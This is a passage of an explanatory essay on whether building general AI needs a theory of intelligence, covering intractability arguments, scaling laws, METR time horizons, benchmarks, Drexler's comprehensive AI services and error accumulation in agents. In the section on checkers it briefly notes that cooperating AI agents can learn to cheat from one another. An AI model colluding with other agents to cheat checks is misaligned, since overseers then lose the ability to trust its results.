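4. If that algorithm clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

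The method must eventually find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and it can't find one if no program beats chance. The procedure is therefore fast and almost always right. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", however impressive it looks, and will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". Van Rooij and Guest write that the Sun will burn out before anyone creates general AI by machine learning.

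Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out the flaw in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), which is that D changes meaning partway through the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Step 1 above relies on the wider meaning, because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance are unrelated to human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on those examples, in which case there is no contradiction. The argument then proves only that some patterns that are simple to compute are very hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

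Guerzhoy shows the extent of the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels on ImageNet pictures". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning these labels is intractable, although neural networks learned them in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 256^10,000 forms, but a program can learn this rule from a modest number of examples because the rule is simple.

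Human behaviour has structure too. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A learning method also has *inductive biases*, which are built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. The network that won ImageNet applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. Although no bias suits every possible distribution, developers need only one that suits the distributions found in the real world.

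Guerzhoy answers one possible defence of the proof, which is that people can follow any algorithm, including ones whose results are unlearnable, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. He replies that people usually need pen and paper for such work, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. No learner could succeed if the data left out the secret key, but that is neither a natural nor an interesting test. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Nobody can currently prove it either way, because the distribution of human behaviour has no mathematical definition.

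The performance of language models is a more direct reason for doubt. Ingenia's target is very low, and predicting the next word of human writing is one version of the task. Language models choose among tens of thousands of possible fragments and do far better than random guessing. Their success at today's lengths doesn't refute van Rooij and colleagues, because intractability is about what happens as situations get longer. But for the same reason, the theorem gives no length at which learning should start to fail. And even if imitating people were intractable, a machine could do a chemist's work well without making a chemist's choices or mistakes. The theorem therefore gives no good reason to think that developers need a theory of intelligence.

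### What evolution proves

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a theory of intelligence. Genes varied, some organisms left more offspring than others, and after more than three billion years there were people. This is the simplest objection to the claim that general intelligence can't come from a process without understanding. Van Rooij and colleagues write that there is no way to automate the creation of minds, but natural selection created minds without supervision. It isn't a counterexample to their theorem, though, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour.

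Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, turns this into a dilemma. If humans arose by a purely physical process and producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP, contrary to what most experts believe, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He finds the unlikely event much harder to accept. Someone who agrees and also believes P ≠ NP should conclude that producing such creatures isn't intractable.

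The possibility that intelligence evolved by an unlikely accident is harder to dismiss than it looks, because of a selection effect. If intelligent life arose on only one planet in a billion billion, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had succeeded. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) examines this problem. One partial answer is that octopuses and crows evolved clever behaviour separately from our own ancestors, so at least part of the path can't have been a fluke, though no other species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence.

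Evolution shows that a process without understanding can produce general intelligence, but not that one will do so soon or with a feasible amount of computation. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that nervous systems had carried out about 10⁴¹ operations during evolution. That is more than a hundred trillion times the computation in the largest AI training runs of 2025, so developers could not succeed by repeating evolution by brute force.

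Training could take far less computation than evolution did. An organism's death provides very little information about which of its genes were at fault, whereas the gradient gives a correction for every parameter at each step of training. Language models also learn from text written by people who were already intelligent, so they start with the products of an intelligence that took billions of years to evolve. But evolution's success doesn't establish how much less computation training needs, or whether today's methods can produce general AI.

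Evolution doesn't show how to control a mind either. Selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who use contraception. They understand the evolutionary function of sex but mostly don't care about fulfilling it. Nobody was trying to control the outcome, so this doesn't show that control is impossible. But people who cite evolution as proof that blind search can build a mind have no similar example of it building one that does what its maker wanted.

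### Building it and knowing what it is

The case for a theory of intelligence is much stronger when the goal is to understand a general AI than when the goal is to build one. Van Rooij and colleagues criticise *makeism*, the belief that cognition can be built and that building it is enough to explain it. Their theorem was meant to refute the first claim. The second is wrong whether or not the theorem holds, as language models already show.

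Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. People wrote Deep Blue by hand, so a programmer can inspect any part of it and see what it does and how it fits with the rest. In a language model, the same behaviour may come from a thousand places. They allow that ChatGPT might stay hard to understand even after decades of study. They now want a science of intelligence for the sake of safety rather than ability.

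An exact copy of a person's brain would be as opaque as a language model, but its makers would still know a good deal about it. They could ask the person's friends and colleagues, and draw on what is known about how humans behave when they are tired, frightened or suddenly powerful. That knowledge would be less reliable if the copy ran much faster than a person or if someone altered it. A trained network has no such history, and it learned to write like people through a different process from the one that shapes humans, so its makers can't assume that it resembles people in ways they haven't tested.

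## How far has AI come by trial, error and empirical rules?

Developers of general models have no theory for working out how large a network to build, how much text to train it on or how big each training step should be. Simon and colleagues say that theory still plays little role in daily practice and that most of today's training methods came from trial and error. But the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat, so developers can't build several versions of their biggest model to find the best design. They experiment on small models and use empirical rules to estimate what will happen with a large one.

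### A rule for spending computing power

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between a larger network and more training text. At the AI company DeepMind, they trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

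L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text the model trains on. E is the loss even a perfect model would have, since no model can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training.

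E, A, B, α and β come from measurement alone. A computer starts with thousands of different guesses for the five numbers, adjusts each guess until the formula matches the measured losses as closely as it can, and keeps the best. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

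The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent.

This example is a real model, Chinchilla. DeepMind had already used about the same computing power to train Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, so the smaller model should have been better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test this, and it beat Gopher and several other larger models on a wide range of tests. One of their methods for choosing its size relied on training runs of at most 3 × 10²¹ operations, and Chinchilla took nearly 200 times that. The extrapolation worked, though few engineers would extrapolate so far from a curve that nobody can derive.

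An earlier rule had worked much less well. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times more computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Several companies then built very large models and trained them on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing model size and the amount of text in equal proportion, and they trace part of the disagreement to how the earlier experiments handled the size of the training steps. Developers normally shrink the steps as a run nears its end, which lowers the loss. Kaplan's group took some of its readings partway through long runs, while the steps were still large, so short training looked less effective than it is. Researchers found the mistake through better-controlled experiments, of the kind Ali Rahimi had asked for in 2017, rather than through theory.

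### Correcting the constants

The 2022 constants were wrong too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) didn't have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they rebuilt 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. The published formula fitted these points badly, and its error bars were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

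The original team confirmed the cause. Its fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made them look so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made things worse. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit was:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives 1.97 instead of 1.94, a difference of less than 2 percent. The two versions differ much more over what a developer should do next. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1 percent larger has to make do with about 1 percent less text. The best division is the one where the gain from the larger model exactly cancels the loss from the missing text:

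α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

With the published constants, the left side comes to 0.028 for Chinchilla and the right side to 0.046, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. With the corrected constants, both sides are 0.028. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter, and theirs about 20. Chinchilla used 20 because Hoffmann and colleagues had two other methods of estimating the best ratio, and both supported that ratio. The corrected formula also has a higher floor E, which leaves a model like Chinchilla less room to improve (0.16 instead of 0.25).

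The original paper also left some doubt about how it had counted each model's parameters, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the key results hold under three different ways of counting. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio of 20 gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. But a company that expects millions of customers also pays each time someone uses the model, so it may do better with a smaller one trained for longer.

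### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Theory has also helped developers choose the settings that they have to fix before a run starts because training doesn't adjust them. The most important is the *learning rate*, the step size η. If it is too small, training is very slow, and if it is too large, the loss rises sharply. Finding the best η on a small model and reusing it on the large one would save compute, but under the usual conventions this fails because the best η changes as the network gets wider.

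Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out a remedy in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), called *maximal update parametrisation*. The idea can be seen in one unit of a network, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights start out random, so the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. But a training step moves all the weights in directions that push h the same way. Under Adam, a very common training algorithm, each weight moves by roughly η, so the n small changes add up to a change in h of about η × n. At the same η, h therefore changes about 16 times as much per step in a network 16 times as wide, which is far too much if η suited the narrower network.

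Dividing η by the same factor corrects this in these layers. If 0.004 is the best learning rate for a network 256 units wide (again, the number is invented), a network 4,096 units wide should use 0.00025. The full method has separate rules for the first and last layers, and Yang and colleagues derived it from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which did better than OpenAI's published model of that size. The tuning used 7 percent as much computing power as the training run.

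Infinitely wide networks had seemed a long way from anything a company would build, so this is a success for theory, and Simon and colleagues count the transfer of settings among the ways theory already supports practice. The help is modest, though. The method keeps a good learning rate good as the network grows, but somebody still has to find that rate by trial and error on the small model. The method also doesn't predict what the large model will be able to do.

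### What the rules leave out

Since nobody can derive the exponents α and β, developers have to measure them again when the data change. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports α as about 0.71 for one collection of web text and 0.57 for a collection of scientific papers. The fitted values also depend on the choice of training runs. If every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, and fitting cannot reliably separate their effects on the loss. On the web text, the fitted value of A was about 187,000 when the runs all had the same ratio and about 119 when the ratio varied. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where very different models fit the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines this effect in scaling laws.

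Such ambiguity does little harm when predicting results close to runs already done, but it does much more when predicting results far from them. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the error of Hoffmann's formula was about four times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A newer formula cut the error far outside the range to about a sixth of what it was with Hoffmann's. But on a fuller set of runs from the same source, it was hardly better than Hoffmann's at long range. Chinchilla was a successful extrapolation, but nobody could have known beforehand how far the curve would hold.

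A bigger limitation is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text, while customers want a model that can do particular tasks, such as fixing a program or reading a contract. Suppose a new skill affects one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss falls by 0.00002, far too little to show up in a fit, although the skill may be very valuable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) examined existing attempts to predict scores on particular tasks. It found that scores followed a predictable curve only 39 percent of the time, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely.

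The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics has come from *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Developers therefore have to build and test a new model to know what it can do.

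### How long a task can a model finish?

One way to test it is to ask how long a job it can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, METR's original method fits a curve of this form to the successes and failures:

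chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The constant k determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals the model's horizon h, that chance is one half. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed four times in five on tasks that take a person a little under 7 hours.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results for November 2026. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

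These figures are imprecise because METR has few very long tasks and, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertain human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

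Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for machines. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A model therefore needs to improve much less to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier progress was easier than the chart suggests, but models have long since passed the 30-minute mark.

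Past forecasts are a reason to be cautious about the trend. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In March, in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecasts much too conservative, because a model released a few weeks after she made them had scored about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours is close to her original guess, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so it doesn't prove that the guess was right.

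### From tests to ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the result, and a lot of work has neither. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI, some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

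Two months later the company published a follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on how unevenly its agents perform. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They completed 79 percent of the checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks in inference (running finished models). Taken at face value, the 46 percent result implies a time horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a ninth of METR's figure.

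The writer and investor Ramez Naam finds a wider gap at a stricter standard, which is how long a task the models can finish four times in five. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own, which Faisal gives as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

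Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He got his METR figures by converting one index of ability into another, and, as he discusses, some of the employees' requests may have been impossible. A skilled colleague wouldn't complete every request employees made either. But impossible requests are unlikely to account for a factor of 33. A more plausible explanation is that office work depends on unwritten knowledge, such as why a program has its odd structure or which results the team already distrusts, and that METR's tasks mostly leave this out.

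The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), tests a much wider range of work. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The average project took a person about 29 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good.

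The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Clients would therefore have accepted almost none of the AI work in 2025, but about two in five of Fable 5.2's projects a year later. The benchmark is probably the best single measure of general ability at paid work, because it covers many trades and people judge the finished product. It leaves out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, which may well be harder for a machine.

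### Proofs and forecasts

In mathematics, models have gone beyond what skilled people had managed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

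The proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Lean's community certified it the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks, which also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines. Nobody could read 17 million lines, but a reader who trusts the checker only needs to confirm that the theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis.

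A proof checker makes it safe to use a method that nobody understands, because the checker rejects every wrong answer, however the model produced it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a proof checker can verify in 30 hours. Most intellectual work has no such checker, so a success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well AI can do management or history.

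Forecasting is a better test of ordinary judgement. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has been comparing a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI systems on the same questions about future events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports the latest comparison, in which ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August. In spring 2025 the lead had been 20 points. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means that the professionals gave the actual outcomes probabilities roughly 22 percent higher than the bots did, and a 0.26-point lead means about a quarter of one percent higher.

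No program can check a forecast when it is made, so AI's skill at forecasting shows that it can judge uncertain evidence too. But forecasting questions are precisely worded and have definite answers within months, and there are thousands of old ones to practise on. Answering them is also a different skill from choosing which questions are worth asking.

### Where people are still ahead

METR's newest tasks try to measure that skill. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. None was good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a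 year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few tasks of this sort, so it can't yet estimate a doubling time for them.

Results on unfamiliar puzzles are harder to interpret. WeirdML V2 is a set of deliberately odd machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing a program. Epoch AI found no acceleration there like the one in ordinary programming and mathematics, and suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that format. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so it could have missed a real change. Models seem to handle new problems well in fields where they have been trained heavily, and less predictably elsewhere. Their results in research mathematics make it hard to argue that they can only repeat what they have seen.

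AI is still weak at long projects. Even a horizon of 27 hours at a 50% success rate is only about three and a half working days, and many professional projects last for months. People on such projects also learn as they go and notice when the original plan no longer makes sense.

How well AI does physical work depends heavily on the setting. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, a rate that would still leave 40 errors in every thousand items. That robot ran models built for robotics and did one kind of job in a known place.

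### Is this near-human general performance?

The answer depends on which human standard AI is measured against. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A "competent" AGI on this scale does at least as well as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

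Today's systems don't meet OpenAI's standard. Much valuable work is physical or involves dealing with other people, and even on self-contained remote projects the best model equals the professional less than half the time. It is less clear whether they meet Morris and colleagues' definition. The best models match or exceed a skilled adult on written tests and software tasks with clear answers. Judging by the Remote Labor Index and METR's design task, they are still below that level when a task requires deciding what a good result would look like.

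The best models already surpass any individual in breadth. No freelancer could do two fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to the standard of the specialists who did the originals, let alone also forecast as well as professionals and prove theorems. Near-human general performance is harder to reach because it means matching skilled people at most kinds of intellectual work, so the machine is compared with an architect at architecture and an animator at animation. The models don't yet meet that definition, though they are far closer than they were in 2025.

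AI developers have come this far without a theory of intelligence, which counts heavily against the claim that nobody could build such systems without first having one. Whether the same methods will close the remaining gap is less certain. A score that rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months could reach 90 percent in another year, or it could stall at the projects whose results are hardest to judge. Extrapolating this trend means relying on another empirical rule, supported by far fewer measurements than Hoffmann's 400 training runs.

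## Can systems with narrow limits add up to general ability?

Broad training produced the models that come closest to general ability today. Before that worked, a more obvious plan was to build many narrow systems and join them. The plan appeals to engineers because they can test each part within its own operating range.

### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules its builders wrote with the help of specialists. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, had about 500 rules for choosing antibiotics. In a 1979 test, eight outside specialists compared treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They judged MYCIN's choices acceptable 65 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for the best Stanford specialist. Around 1980 another program, PROSPECTOR, correctly predicted where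 drillers would find more molybdenum ore at a site in Washington State. Companies invested heavily in such programs during the 1980s.

In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used cholera to illustrate the limits of MYCIN's rules. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the gut, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but without fluids the patient would die of dehydration long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN had no rule about fluids and could not detect that one was missing.

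Nobody managed to merge these programs into something broader. Stanford researchers removed MYCIN's medical rules and reused the rest of the program for other subjects, such as lung disease, but each subject needed a new set of rules. Joining MYCIN to PROSPECTOR would have produced a program that could only treat meningitis and find ore. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to supply the missing common sense by hand. It had not led to general AI after almost four decades and tens of millions of statements.

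### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler revived the plan for trained networks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that general ability could come from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with bounded time and resources. He contrasts this with the usual picture of artificial general intelligence as a single agent that pursues its own goals and improves itself.

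A service can draw on broad knowledge and still perform a narrow task. In Drexler's example, a translation system with knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology will translate books better, but all it does is turn one text into another. He compares the whole collection of services to a large company. No employee is an expert in all of organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but the company can do all four, and the managers who coordinate the work need only a little knowledge of each.

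The collection becomes general because some services build new services. They interpret a request, suggest a design, build and test it, and monitor the result in use. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A request that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a slower service that trains a new system for it. If that fails, a still slower service researches new training methods. The first request of a given kind takes more resources, but later ones can use the system built for it.

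He also suggests how to match requests to services. A network can turn a description of a task into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that similar tasks get similar vectors. If q is the vector for a request and v the vector for a service, a common measure of how close they are is:

similarity = (q · v) / (|q| |v|)

The score equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and is usually close to 0 for unrelated ones. The system sends the request to the service with the highest score. The online retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of search to recommend products.

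### Would one agent do better?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had discussed these ideas with Drexler and was sceptical. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he agrees that services may well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

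Ngo argues that many tasks don't split cleanly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services need the same abilities, it is probably more efficient to build those abilities once. Whatever combines the services for a new task must also understand the world broadly and follow long plans, which makes it look a lot like the general agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

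Drexler's report answers some of this. It treats coordination as one more service, which overlaps only slightly with the specialist knowledge it coordinates. It also argues that putting everything inside one system hides the structure of the task without removing it. Ngo expected this answer, and thought the real disagreement was about how well a coordinator made of bounded parts would compete with one that learned the whole job.

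The writer Gwern Branwen makes a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool calculates the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. Branwen argues that competition will push people towards agents, partly because waiting for a person takes time. If people account for a share w of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/w times as fast, so when w is one half, even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed.

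Branwen also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. It can also choose just to answer the question, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough experience to learn when acting helps.

In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that many useful services, such as self-driving cars, are agents, but with bounded goals. He thought machines would take over fast decisions, while people kept the slow, strategic ones and chose among options that the machines prepared. Separate development services could choose the data and design the networks, so the finished product wouldn't have to improve itself. This answers Branwen's point about intelligence fairly well, but it answers the point about competition less well because, as Ngo says, a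 chief executive who can't improve on the machine's advice is no longer needed.

### Gaps between the ranges

Suppose there are m services with operating ranges C₁ to Cₘ, and C is everything that users may ask for. Together the services cover C if:

C ⊆ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₘ

General ability is hard to build from narrow systems because real requests combine several features. A legal question may involve a particular country, industry, language and type of contract. With 50 possibilities for each, there are 6.25 million combinations, and a service that has handled each possibility separately may still fail on a new combination.

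Gaps would do less harm if the system always noticed them. But a search for the most similar service always returns one, even when none is suitable, so the designer has to set a minimum score below which the system refuses or asks for help. In an invented example, 200 out of 10,000 requests fit no service, and the minimum score catches 90 percent of those but also rejects 5 percent of the requests that do fit. The system then catches 180 gaps, misses 20 and raises 490 false alarms, so nearly three quarters of its alarms are false. A higher minimum score would miss fewer gaps only by raising more false alarms.

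Drexler's gap-filling services can't help until something notices the gap. With MYCIN, noticing it was the doctor's job, and McCarthy expected doctors to know that a cholera patient needs fluids. To notice gaps without a person, a system needs to know more about the world than any one of its narrow services does. That supports Ngo's argument that at least one part of the collection has to be broad.

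### How errors accumulate

A collection that covers every task can still fail on long ones. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the result, then:

chance of success = pⁿ

A system that gets 99 percent of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. To complete it 90 percent of the time, it would have to get about 99.9 percent of steps right.

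Checking changes this considerably. Suppose a checker looks at each step, never rejects correct work, and misses a fraction m of the errors. The system repeats a step until the checker accepts it. If each attempt is independent, the chance that an accepted step is correct is:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99 and a checker misses one error in ten, the probability of success per step rises to p′, about 0.999, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. A perfect checker would raise that chance to 100 percent, which is why proof checkers help so much.

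Retrying helps only if a later attempt can succeed where an earlier one failed. Suppose one step in a hundred is of a kind the system always gets wrong. It still gets 99 percent of steps right on average, and a 100-step task still has a 37 percent chance of containing no such step. But the other 63 percent of tasks fail however often the system retries.

Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. METR has run the same model on the same task several times, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these runs by Nguyen and Fithian. In 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. So a model that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again than the simple formula assumes.

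A second model can help check the first if it makes different mistakes, but two models trained on similar data may miss the same errors. Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another. Checking afterwards cannot undo a step such as sending an email or paying a bill. Much office work has no reliable checker, since judging a business plan, for example, is nearly as hard as writing one.

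### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results on how long a task AI agents can finish looked a lot like pⁿ. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, where a minute means a minute of the time a skilled person would need. The agent then has a half-life h, like a radioactive atom, and for a task of length t:

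chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes half of all one-day jobs would finish a quarter of all two-day jobs.

The formula also gives the length of task an agent can finish with 80 percent success (about a third of h), 90 percent (a seventh) and 99 percent (a seventieth). METR had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. Ord's formula predicts 19 minutes at 80 percent, which was within the margin of error.

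Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that newer models were much better than an older one at changing course after a mistake instead of repeating it.

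In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added one more number to the formula:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^a)

If a is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if a is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of a were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as h, the chance of success is 6 percent with a constant rate, 20 percent with a = 0.6, and 31 percent with a = 0.37.

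The new formula predicts more success on long tasks than a constant failure rate does, but it shortens the tasks an agent can do with high reliability. For an agent with a half-life of 27 hours, the constant rate implies 99 percent success on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. With a = 0.6, the limit is under a minute and a half. Ord adds that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent limit about 20 times as long. The measurements aren't enough to determine which is right, so nobody knows how long a task these agents can do with the reliability that much useful work requires.

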